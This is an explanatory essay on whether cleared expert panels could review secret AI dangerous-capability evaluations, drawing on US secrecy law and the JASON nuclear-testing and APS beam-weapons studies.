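# Cleared scientific advisory panels as a model for reviewing restricted AI evaluations

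## Restricted evaluations and the scientists cleared to review them

A cleared panel is a group of experts, most of them from outside the body that commissions the work, who hold security clearances and review secret material. For decades American agencies have used such panels to review work that was closed to ordinary scientific criticism, on nuclear warheads, beam weapons, a secret cipher and models of bioterrorism risk. Some testing of AI models now happens under similar conditions. Governments classify some of what they learn about a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons, and companies withhold some of what they learn about their own products, so an outside scientist who doubts the published conclusion often cannot check it. The problem is growing, since in June 2026 the White House ordered several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities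 of advanced models. Judging whether a cleared panel could audit such tests means looking partly at how the older panels performed and partly at secrecy rules that few people outside government encounter.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as launching a cyberattack or making a weapon.

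Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises to evaluate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes how these work. Testers hide a "flag" inside a target computer system, give the model some tools, a prompting procedure and help in recovering from errors, and leave it to find a way in. Software can score the attempt because the model either finds the flag or does not. The institute cautions that performance varies greatly between kinds of cyber tasks, so a low score on one is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

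In biology, the more informative tests involve people. Researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The model's uplift is how much better people perform the task with the model than without it. The result depends heavily on the choice of stand-in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two differing results. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage bench task. Writing a plan and carrying one out are different skills, and a reader told only that a test found "uplift" or "no uplift" cannot tell which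 skill it measured.

### What testers withhold

An evaluation is restricted when a government classifies its methods, data or results, or a company withholds them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 things that a public report on a chemical or biological test should disclose, and the list also shows what a report can omit.

The test items, meaning the actual questions or tasks, are the most obvious material to restrict. A virology question hard enough to test a model may also teach a reader something dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a report print a redacted sample, and in their own example the redactions remove about a thousand words of laboratory procedure. Testers also have a reason unrelated to danger to keep questions private, since a later model may be trained on questions that circulate and score well from memory.

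Model settings can decide the result of an evaluation. They include the exact version of the model, the safeguards left switched on, and the elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered. For this reason the AI Security Institute asks companies for a version without the usual training to refuse, but it still thought its elicitation was far from matching what a determined attacker might achieve.

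Testers may also withhold the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, which would show a critic whether it failed for lack of skill or because a tool broke. They may publish a score without the number of runs behind it, or publish no score at all. Testers also set a pass mark, the score at which they treat a capability as present or absent. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a score under 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, while a higher score only calls for more testing. Testers who set the mark after seeing the score can choose the result, and McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether the testers set it in advance.

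### Two kinds of secrecy

In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for how the government classifies information. An authorised official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The level depends on the expected damage, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. People who leak classified material can go to prison.

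Confidentiality is a private arrangement. A company withholds its test results because it owns them, and it binds employees and outside testers by contract. Someone who breaks the contract usually faces dismissal or a lawsuit, though stealing trade secrets is also a crime.

A security clearance covers only classified material, so even a physicist with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read an AI company's transcripts. Nor does signing the company's confidentiality agreement give a consultant access to a government laboratory's classified files. If an agency runs a classified attack scenario on a model that the company has not yet released, the resulting file can fall under both regimes, and a reviewer needs the consent of both the government and the company. The White House order, however, leaves nuclear weapons design to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. US officials have long interpreted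 the act as covering design data even when a private person produced them, so government secrecy rules may apply to a company's own results if it tests its model on bomb design.

### Clearances and need to know

Under the order, a person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know.

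Scientists cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency must establish that a person needs access before it starts the paperwork, so an independent scientist must first find a sponsor, the body that commissions and pays for a panel's review. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, divides the process that follows into initiation, investigation and adjudication. The candidate supplies a personal history, investigators check it, and officials decide whether to trust the candidate with secrets. Continuous vetting, which relies heavily on automated record checks, lasts as long as the person holds the clearance.

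Security clearances take months. The trade site ClearanceJobs, citing the defence agency that runs most investigations, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a lower average of 148 days for its high-risk category, which includes Top Secret cases, in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. That average excludes the slowest tenth of cases and is still nearly double the 75-day target. Older figures are less reliable, because GAO found that much of the data officials gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. By comparison, the AI Security Institute expected its most intensive tier of model testing to take several weeks. If a panel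 recruits uncleared members when a worrying result comes in, they will probably still be waiting for their clearances when the model goes on sale.

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance may see particular information only if they also need it for an assigned task. The White House order defines need to know as a determination made within the executive branch and tied to a lawful and authorised government function. A government briefing booklet, reposted by The Black Vault, makes whoever holds the information responsible for confirming the other person's identity, clearance and need to know before sharing it.

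This makes a panel's terms of reference, the written question it must answer, unusually important. Members may need files that bear on the question, but they can expect not to see any others. The officials who decide which files are relevant may well work for the agency whose results are under review. The order allows agencies to waive need to know for historians and certain former officials, but it has no such waiver for a scientist who only wants to check a result.

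A reviewer gives up some freedom of speech in exchange for access. The standard nondisclosure agreement lasts for life. Some agreements, especially those for intelligence material, also require prepublication review, so the signer must submit relevant writing to the government before showing it to a publisher. The courts enforce this requirement. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped the review, although the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets.

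The White House order also imposes smaller restraints. A leak does not declassify a document, so a panel member may have to keep silent about something newspapers have already printed. The order encourages anyone with authorised access to challenge a classification they think improper, and it allows appeals, but not for documents in prepublication review. A panel member attacked in public therefore cannot respond by releasing a classified file that would settle the matter, and a dissenter may be unable to explain why they disagree.

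### What an advisory panel does

Panel members usually read reports, hear briefings and question the staff who did the work, and they may ask for a further calculation. They seldom run their own experiments, so the quality of a review depends heavily on what the sponsor shows them. They then write findings and recommendations, which the sponsor may adopt, shelve or ignore.

The report often has two parts, a public text and a classified annex. The executive order favours this split when secrets make up only a small share of a document. The government reviews the public text for secrets before publication. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide error or prevent embarrassment, but readers of the public text cannot see what the government removed or judge whether it had to be removed.

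Many of these panels come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Broadly, the Act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group for advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee must have a charter and members with a fair balance of views. It must announce its meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes, and a federal official must approve its agenda and attend. Unless Congress or the president provides otherwise, the committee can only give advice.

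The Act also lets an agency head close all or part of a meeting by stating in writing that the discussion would disclose matters on a statutory list, which includes properly classified information and confidential commercial information. An agency could therefore close a meeting to protect an AI company's data as well as its own. The duties to keep minutes and balance the membership still apply when a meeting is closed. The Act does not cover committees of the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence, and committees of the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, follow special rules.

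### Why replication fails, and three tests of standing

Scientists normally settle doubts about a result by repeating the work, but an outsider trying to repeat a restricted evaluation may lack the questions, the model version, the elicitation methods and the pass mark. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not permit replication, because the test may have used private models, software or questions. A conflicting result would also prove little, because a university group that writes its own questions and gets a lower score may have exposed an error, or it may have written harder questions or elicited less of the model's capability.

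McCaslin and colleagues propose that when a developer must leave sensitive details out of a published report, it give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. Readers rely on that party's word, much as readers of a cleared panel's public report do, so it is important to know when such statements have deserved to be believed.

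A panel's standing is the weight its verdict carried, and it has three measures. The first is use, meaning whether decisions followed the verdict. The second is acceptance, meaning whether informed critics believed the verdict, including those with no reason to please the sponsor. The third is later correctness, meaning whether subsequent evidence upheld it.

An agency can act on a panel's verdict that later proves wrong, as an invented example shows. The agency runs a secret trial and finds that a chatbot gives novices no real help in growing a dangerous bacterium. Five cleared microbiologists review the results and agree, so the agency drops its objections to the chatbot's release. Some years later the agency declassifies the trial, and another team notices that the testers had left the safeguards on, so the chatbot refused most of the questions. The team repeats the trial with the safeguards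 off and finds that the chatbot helps novices substantially. Sponsors also sometimes ignore panels that are right.

None of the three tests is fully reliable. A sponsor may follow a verdict because it is convenient, and critics may defer to famous panel members. Whether the verdict later proves correct is the most valuable test but the hardest to apply, because the secret usually has to come out first. Under the White House order, an official who cannot name an earlier date marks information for declassification after ten years, or after as many as 25 if it is sensitive enough. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret even longer.

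## JASON and the reliability of nuclear weapons

JASON is a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, who study technical problems for the US government and hold clearances to work on secret ones. Its studies of nuclear warheads were a hard test for a cleared panel, because presidents and Congress had to act on the conclusions while outsiders could check very little of the evidence. In the most consequential study, in 1995, JASON examined whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without exploding any more of them.

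### Membership, summers and money

Senior scientists and government advisers founded JASON in 1960 to draw younger people into national security work. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member, explains in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995) that most members are academics, so they do most of the work in a summer session of six or seven weeks, with two short meetings in Washington in spring and autumn. In 1995 about 50 members were producing roughly ten substantial reports each summer. Garwin estimated that about half of JASON's reports were unclassified, and members had begun trying to produce open versions of the secret ones.

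JASON's members elect their successors, and a steering committee of members oversees the work. A sponsor therefore chooses the question but not the people who answer it, whereas an agency that creates its own advisory committee usually appoints the members.

The sponsor's power over JASON is financial. The group has always relied on a larger institution to handle its contracts and administration: first the Institute for Defense Analyses, then SRI International, and by 1995 MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government. An agency pays MITRE, which supports the scientists. If the agency holding the main contract ends it, the group may be unable to take on any work.

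### The question in 1995

Congress had imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, and by 1995 American diplomats were negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Officials disagreed over whether the treaty should allow very small nuclear explosions and, if so, what the size limit should be. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design and maintain the warheads, commissioned JASON to work out how much tests of different sizes would add to confidence in the weapons the country planned to keep.

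A modern warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell, called the pit, starting a fission chain reaction. A small amount of hydrogen gas inside the pit then begins to fuse and releases a burst of neutrons, which cause much more of the plutonium to fission. Designers call this boosting. The boosted primary ignites the second stage, the secondary, which supplies most of the weapon's energy. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to ignite the secondary, in which case the weapon would release only a small fraction of its intended energy.

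Fourteen people signed *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995). Sidney Drell, a physicist at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, chaired the study and brought in four people who had spent their careers in the weapons laboratories. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had designed primaries, and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos had designed secondaries. Robert Peurifoy had run Sandia's work on the non-nuclear parts, such as those for arming and fuzing. Garwin also had weapons experience, having done much of the design for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

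For each weapon type due to stay in service, the group reviewed how the laboratories had developed, tested and certified it, whether it showed signs of ageing, and how large its performance margin was. The margin is the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needs from it. The review drew on the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years.

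Drell and colleagues stated three assumptions: the United States would keep a credible nuclear deterrent, continue to support non-proliferation, and need no new warhead designs. The third assumption mattered a lot because a country that wants new designs has a much stronger reason to test.

### What tests of each size would add

The panel's first conclusion was that the United States could have high confidence in its existing warheads. It judged further experiments according to their size.

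| Nuclear yield | What the experiment could show | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the material never reaches criticality | How weapons materials behave under realistic conditions | Useful, and a treaty should allow it |
| Under 4 pounds of TNT (a "hydronuclear" test) | At best, that an accidental detonation of the explosive gives no nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
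| Up to 100 tons | Some of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts | Some value, but only if testing never stops |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a seriously defective weapon works | Possibly necessary one day, after leaving the treaty |

The panel saw little value in hydronuclear tests because a real primary is far too powerful for them. Engineers have to weaken it first, for instance by using less explosive or a less reactive pit, and the weakened device then reveals little about small changes in the real one. Garwin recounts that the laboratories ran about 55 such tests during an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961. The tests were useful then for confirming that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its explosive detonated at a single point, as it might in a crash, because scientists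 could not establish this with the computers of the time. By 1995, in the panel's view, the laboratories could use data from past tests to validate computer models of such accidents.

The case for 500-ton tests was better. The laboratories replace components as they age, and a replacement made by a new process may differ slightly from the original. If a small test showed that boosting began normally, designers could extrapolate with some confidence to the full yield. Drell and colleagues accepted this argument but noted that the replacements would come years or decades later, so tests held only in the first few years of a treaty could not cover them. Testing would have to continue indefinitely, which would turn the comprehensive ban into a limit on the size of tests.

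Garwin added that nobody had established how closely the start of boosting correlated with the performance of the whole primary. A faulty weapon could pass if the start of boosting were less sensitive to defects than the full yield. If it were more sensitive, a good weapon could fail, and the laboratories might redesign it and then need a full-size test of the new design.

The panel gave priority to closer inspection of ageing warheads, the ability to remake their parts, and wider performance margins, rather than to testing. Engineers could widen a margin by adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often. The panel also warned against changing the designs, even to improve them.

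Supporters of testing could point to past problems with deployed weapons. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (1995), Jon Kyl of Arizona read out figures from Livermore showing that a third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, testing had also revealed the problem. Given this record, it was reasonable to ask why future designs would not need tests too.

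Drell and colleagues had also examined the past failures and traced most of them to incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers then had weaker computers. A design fault is present from the start, so once engineers have found and fixed it, the old failure rate is a poor guide to future failures. This answers Livermore's figures well, but it does not cover faults that appear only with age, and the panel admitted that accumulated changes might eventually erode confidence. Readers of the unclassified summary could not check the diagnosis because the summary listed none of the individual failures. For emergencies, the panel relied on the treaty's standard escape clause, which lets a country withdraw to protect its "supreme national interest".

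### Two senators and half a conclusion

The panel agreed on its summary by 16 July 1995. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior civilian and military officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories, and they received copies. The four-page summary contained no secrets, but it belonged to the Energy Department, which had not yet cleared it for release.

On 4 August the Senate debated whether to spend $50 million preparing for hydronuclear tests. Opponents cited a 1994 JASON study, which had opposed such tests on balance. Harry Reid of Nevada replied that they should have read the newer report, and quoted two sentences from it. They described small underground tests as "of limited value" and said that experiments "that do not reach criticality" were useful and that a treaty should allow them. Kyl read the same two sentences and said he did not want to quote selectively.

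Both senators took the second sentence as support for hydronuclear tests. But the panel was endorsing experiments with no nuclear yield, whereas a hydronuclear test barely reaches criticality and produces a small yield. A few lines later, in a passage neither senator read out, the panel found that nobody had made a persuasive case for using hydronuclear tests to detect small changes in performance. John Glenn of Ohio, arguing the other side, could not correct the two senators and could only tell the Senate that he had asked for clarification.

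Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then called Senator James Exon, who was leading the opposition to the funding, and sent him the full summary. Exon had it printed in the official record, and the department cleared it for release the same day. The Senate kept the funding despite the correction. Spring (1995), a critic of the study, gives the vote as 56 to 44 in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*.

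The Energy Department had created part of this problem by briefing officials before publishing. This let copies circulate among people who could quote from them, while other senators had nothing to check the quotations against. The distinction was also easy to miss, because the two kinds of experiment use similar materials and differ only in whether they produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

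### How far the study moved the president

On 11 August, a week after the release, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a test ban with no permitted yield. According to *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests*, a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times, he gave up the 4-pound exemption his negotiators had wanted and rejected a Pentagon proposal for 500-ton tests over the next decade. The panel had just advised the administration that 4-pound tests were unnecessary and 500-ton tests were not essential, provided the government looked after the warheads in other ways.

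The terms of the decision also resemble the panel's advice. Clinton attached safeguards that included a programme of laboratory research on the stockpile, a basic ability to resume testing, and use of the escape clause if a serious defect appeared.

Other pressures pushed the same way, however. In May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to make it permanent, after the nuclear powers promised a test ban by 1996. France had provoked international protests by announcing a new series of nuclear tests in the Pacific. Leo Florick, an Air Force officer who had worked on nuclear policy, thought the zero-yield decision a mistake. He reports in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (1996) that the State and Defense departments favoured allowing small tests, while the arms control agency and the Energy Department's headquarters favoured zero. The weapons laboratories sided with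 the Defense Department, but the Energy Department's headquarters overruled them.

The panel found that its conclusions were consistent with a permanent test ban, but it did not explicitly recommend a zero-yield treaty. It left others to weigh the modest technical value of 500-ton tests against their cost and diplomatic effect. Most likely, Clinton had political reasons to choose zero, and the study weakened the main technical objection. He would have found it harder to overrule the Pentagon and the laboratories if experienced weapons designers had not endorsed the opposite view.

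### Who believed it

Several opponents rejected the panel as well as its conclusions. One senator had quoted the summary in August. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995) for 5 September, he called it a political report with largely preordained conclusions and suggested that the group contained perhaps an expert or two. The list of authors refutes the second claim. He also claimed that some members of the study group supported hydronuclear tests and that the wording was vague because the group had needed a consensus. These claims are harder to dismiss because the summary recorded no individual views and the full report was secret.

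Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, raised a better objection. He could not see what had changed since 1990, when Drell chaired a panel for the House Armed Services Committee that concluded tests were needed, or since 1992, when Drell stood by that view. Part of the explanation may be that the two panels faced different problems. The 1990 panel wanted to make warheads safer, for example by fitting explosives less likely to go off in a fire, and such changes can require a new design and therefore a test. In 1995 Drell assumed there would be no new designs. Spring rejected that assumption too, because he expected the country to need a new missile to replace the ageing Minuteman III. A reader who agreed with him had good reason to set aside the 1995 panel's conclusion, even if they accepted its physics.

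It is difficult to judge whether the panel was right. For at least the next 25 years, the United States maintained its warheads without a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories reported on their condition every year without calling for one. Committees of the National Academies later reached broadly similar conclusions about the stockpile. But all of these judgements rest on inspections, calculations and experiments without a nuclear yield. A series of full-size tests could show that the panel was wrong, but a test ban is meant to prevent such tests.

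### The charge that JASON is not independent

Conservatives complained that JASON was too friendly to arms control, while critics of nuclear weapons thought it was too close to the Energy Department. *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (Mello, 1995) sets out the critics' case in a review of JASON's 1994 study of "stockpile stewardship", the department's plan to replace nuclear tests with computer simulation and large experimental machines.

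Greg Mello, an activist in New Mexico, made two charges, the first about money. Many of the 17 authors had worked for institutions that the Energy Department funded, and Drell's accelerator centre received about $180 million a year from the department. Mello argued that people find it hard to be dispassionate when their institution's survival may be at stake, but he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

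The second charge was about the terms of reference. The department had asked whether its programme would contribute to science, the laboratories' skills and confidence in the warheads, but not which of the expensive machines were necessary, whether a cheaper approach would do, or what the programme would cost. Almost any large research programme contributes something to science, so the answer was bound to be favourable. Mello reported that the department was pleased with the draft and planned to reprint it for wide distribution. He added that officials always select the classified information a panel sees, and that JASON had been badly wrong before, when it encouraged the Pentagon's plans for an "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam.

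JASON's later record partly answers that objection. A year after the stewardship study, under the same chairman, it told the Energy Department that the small tests the department's laboratories wanted were of little value. The 1995 question was also better, because it let the panel rank testing against inspection, repair and wider margins. Garwin called the result by far the most exhaustive independent look at the subject, although he helped write it.

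The reply has limits. The department's headquarters preferred a zero-yield ban, so the panel agreed with the people who had commissioned it when it contradicted the laboratories. The panel also endorsed the stewardship programme, whose cost Florick put at $70 billion over 20 years. He thought a sceptic might see the programme as a way for the department's scientists to acquire new equipment. Nobody has shown that members shaped their findings to suit the department. Mello's criticism of the 1994 question still stands, because even a panel of complete integrity would have struggled to answer it unfavourably.

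JASON showed its independence most clearly in 2002, when it refused to admit members chosen by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then held its main contract. JASON kept control of its membership but nearly lost its work when DARPA ended its support. Some months later, the Pentagon office responsible for defence research as a whole took over the contract.

### How long plutonium lasts

Without testing, the reliability of the weapons depended partly on how long their plutonium pits would last. Each plutonium atom that decays damages the metal around it and leaves helium behind. If the damage eventually changed how the pit behaves under compression, the primary might produce less than its intended yield. The United States had closed its pit factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, after production stopped in 1989, so the lifetime of the existing pits determined how soon it would need a new factory.

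Earlier official estimates had put the minimum lifetime of plutonium pits at about 45 to 60 years. In the early 2000s the laboratories produced new figures, partly by mixing a faster-decaying form of plutonium into samples so that decades of damage built up in a few years. JASON reviewed this work in 2006 for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme. It concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years as far as plutonium ageing was concerned. For types with shorter estimates, the laboratories had proposed or begun measures to address the problem. NNSA publicly adopted a lower figure of at least 85 years for most pits.

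The review came out when the Bush administration wanted to build a new design called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Critics in Congress took the 2006 figures as evidence that there was no hurry, and Congress refused to fund the warhead for the 2008 fiscal year. The administration answered that plutonium was only one of many ageing parts and that a new warhead would have other advantages, such as better safety. JASON had not assessed those advantages in its lifetime review, so the review could weaken only one of the arguments for the new warhead.

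In November 2019 JASON returned to the subject in a short unclassified letter that was more cautious and gave no new lifetime figure. The members wrote that the laboratories had not given the study of plutonium ageing enough priority over the previous decade, and urged a focused programme of experiments and calculations. They advised that in the meantime the country should re-establish pit manufacturing as quickly as possible to guard against the uncertainty.

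After the 2019 letter, NNSA could cite JASON in support of its plans. Congress had already written into law a goal of 80 new pits a year by 2030, and the agency wanted two factories to meet it. Opponents pointed out that the letter had not found any pit close to failure and had not withdrawn the 2006 estimate. Both sides were right about the text. A pit may well last a century, but a country that cannot make replacements may still want the capacity to do so in case it does not. How much capacity to build, and how soon, is partly a matter of budgets and risk, and neither the 2006 review nor the 2019 letter showed that 80 pits a year was the right number.

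### Losing the contract, and getting it back

When JASON wrote the 2019 letter, it depended on NNSA for its survival. The Pentagon had decided that spring not to renew JASON's main contract. The decision became public in April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it with the head of NNSA at a House hearing. She had heard of some action by the Pentagon and had asked her staff to find out more. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, reported that even insiders found the Pentagon's reasoning obscure.

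The contract mattered to the whole government because other agencies could use it to order their own studies. The State Department, for example, had consulted JASON about the noises that American diplomats recorded in Havana. Leone (2019) reports in *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* that NNSA had three studies under way or planned, on plutonium ageing, the detection of nuclear explosions, and the cyber security of operating equipment.

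Members of Congress from both parties and both chambers protested the cancellation in a letter of 3 May, which the Federation of American Scientists (2019) published. They warned that it could damage national security and called for a permanent home for JASON. In June, NNSA gave the group a $5 million contract, but the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor noted that it covered only NNSA's work and other agencies could not use it. Defense Daily's *House Panel's NNSA Funding Bill Tees Up More Work for JASON* reported that House appropriators directed NNSA to give the group at least one new study. NNSA extended its contract in January 2020 for up to a year, and Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* described the plutonium study as complete and classified.

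JASON advised faster pit production while its only secure contract came from NNSA, the agency that wanted to produce the pits. No evidence has emerged that the contract affected the advice, and JASON's letter criticized the neglect of research at NNSA's own laboratories. But outsiders who saw only the unclassified letter, and not the classified study behind it, could not rule out such influence. A panel with several paying sponsors would face less suspicion of this kind, and JASON had several under its old Pentagon contract.

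Congress then ordered the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon requested no money for JASON the following year, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in December 2020, and the House added $3 million to cover overheads. The Pentagon also said it would invite bids for the administrative work MITRE was doing.

MITRE kept the work of managing JASON's contracts, logistics and security, which came up for competition again in 2026. In May the Pentagon's administrative office asked which organisations might want to support the group, with replies due by 3 June, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). HigherGov's copy of the notice, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, stated that JASON had about 70 scholars as members and that MITRE's contract would end on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon planned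 to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, because it wanted unbiased research.

In January 2017, JASON also released an unclassified study of AI for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The members were impressed by the progress of deep learning, the method behind today's models, but doubted that engineers could verify such systems as they verify ordinary software. The study surveyed a field of research, mostly from open sources, at a time when no chatbot could plausibly have helped anyone make a weapon. JASON's work on warheads is a closer precedent for judging a secret test of a particular model, which the AI study did not require members to do.

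## The American Physical Society's 1987 study of beam weapons

In a speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles before they reached the United States. Much of the early hope for the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), rested on directed-energy weapons, which would attack missiles with lasers or beams of atomic particles. Physicists disagreed over whether such weapons could work, and those outside the programme had no good way to find out because much of the research was secret. The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, set up a cleared panel to examine the question. Unlike JASON's four-page summary on nuclear testing, the panel's public report included figures that other physicists could recalculate.

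### What a beam weapon had to do

The best time to attack a long-range missile is in its first few minutes, when its burning engine is easy to see and it still carries all its warheads. Later it releases the warheads along with decoys such as balloons, and the defence has to tell them apart. In *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis calculated that the Soviet Union could put up half a million or more objects. Even if the defence destroyed 80 per cent of the missiles early, 100,000 or more objects would remain.

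Beams appealed to planners because they cross a thousand kilometres in a few thousandths of a second. But the weapon had to concentrate enough energy on one spot of a missile to damage it, then turn quickly to the next missile. Designers could put a laser in orbit or build it on the ground and direct its beam with mirrors in space. In both designs, the equipment in space had to survive an attack.

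### A panel the programme did not hire

The Society's council authorised the study in November 1983, hoping the study group would see classified information. The Pentagon's head of research endorsed the idea within weeks, writing that an independent study could help unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims. *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (Lubkin, 1987) reports that by June 1985 the president's science adviser and the director of the SDI office had also promised to cooperate. The group saw secret material and had extensive help from government laboratories and contractors.

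The science adviser had offered to look for federal money, but the study used none. Two private foundations gave $200,000 each, and the Society paid the rest. The SDI office therefore did not choose the question or the members, but it still controlled access to its secrets, and the group could not publish without its approval.

Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories chaired the group. Bloembergen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Patel had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Several of the 16 members worked for military or weapons laboratories, including the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia, and most of the others came from universities. The chairmen later described the members' political views as widely divergent, but all of the members agreed to the report.

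The study was limited to the physics and engineering of beam weapons. It did not cover costs, the software that would run a battle, or interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it.

### Measuring the distance

For each technology, the group compared the best performance anyone had demonstrated with the performance a weapon would need, and usually expressed the gap in orders of magnitude. The table uses the group's figures, but the ratios for the free-electron laser and the electron beam are calculated from those figures.

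| Technology | Achieved | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | Over 200 kilowatts as first printed, over 1 megawatt as corrected | At least 20 megawatts | 100 as first printed, 20 as corrected |
| Chemical laser (iodine) | 5 kilowatts | No figure given | At least 100,000 |
| Excimer laser | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules | At least 10,000 |
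| Free-electron laser | About 1 megawatt at its peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at its peak | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Neutral particle beam | The necessary current or the necessary particle energy, but not both together | Both together | About 100 |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 metres | Over 1,000 kilometres | About 10,000 |
| X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion | A demonstration | No figure given | No figure given |

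The excimer laser shows how the calculation works. It passes electricity or an electron beam through a gas such as krypton fluoride, which then emits a pulse of ultraviolet light. The group considered a laser on the ground, whose beam would rise through the atmosphere to a relay mirror, pass to a second mirror and strike the missile. The group assumed that only a quarter of the energy would arrive, and the chairmen later estimated that the missile had to receive at least about 25 megajoules. The laser therefore had to produce about 100 megajoules, which was about 10,000 times the 10 kilojoules or so that the best single module produced.

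Engineers might close the gap by combining the beams of many smaller lasers, but the group estimated that the methods for doing this also needed to improve at least a hundredfold.

Readers can learn a good deal from a gap like this without learning the weapon's design. The group could calculate what a weapon needed largely from open physics, using inputs such as the distance to the missile, the energy that damages its skin and the losses along the way, and other physicists could check the result. The achieved figure describes only the laser's output, and knowing that a pulse carries 10 kilojoules is not enough to build the laser. If the output is secret, a panel can publish only the gap, rounded to a power of ten. However, a reader who can calculate the requirement can still divide it by the gap to estimate the secret figure.

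Publishing a gap also requires a known target. For the X-ray laser, probably the most secret device on the list, the group reported only that scientists had demonstrated one and that nobody had proved that a militarily useful version was possible. Outsiders learned much less from this than they would have from a number.

The group found too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible. It estimated that every existing candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. It thought an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research, even in the best circumstances, and did not expect beam weapons to form a substantial part of a missile defence before 2000.

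### Seven months of classification review

On 25 September 1986 the group sent the SDI office more than 800 typed pages that it believed contained no secrets. In December the office replied that it considered roughly half of the text classified. Shortly before Christmas the two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph. Members then revised the disputed sections. In many cases they supplied their own calculations or references to published work, which weaken the case for withholding a fact by showing that a physicist can derive it without classified information.

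At the end of January an SDI official said the report would probably appear in a couple of weeks. It then went to lawyers and classification officials across the government, including the State and Energy departments and all three military services. On 21 March Patel received a version with cuts, which he and his colleagues rejected because they considered the missing passages crucial. Negotiations restored some of those passages. As Lubkin recounts, the office asked for a few last changes on 10 April, and the Society released the report on 23 April, almost seven months after the group had submitted it.

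The Society had also appointed six senior physicists to review the study. Their chairman, George Pake, called the final deletions small but significant. The deletions mainly removed details of some of the ways the Soviet Union could defeat a defence, which left a gap in the public case against such weapons. Pake assured readers that no secret information would overturn the report's basic conclusions. Outsiders had to trust Pake on this, but they could check much of the arithmetic themselves.

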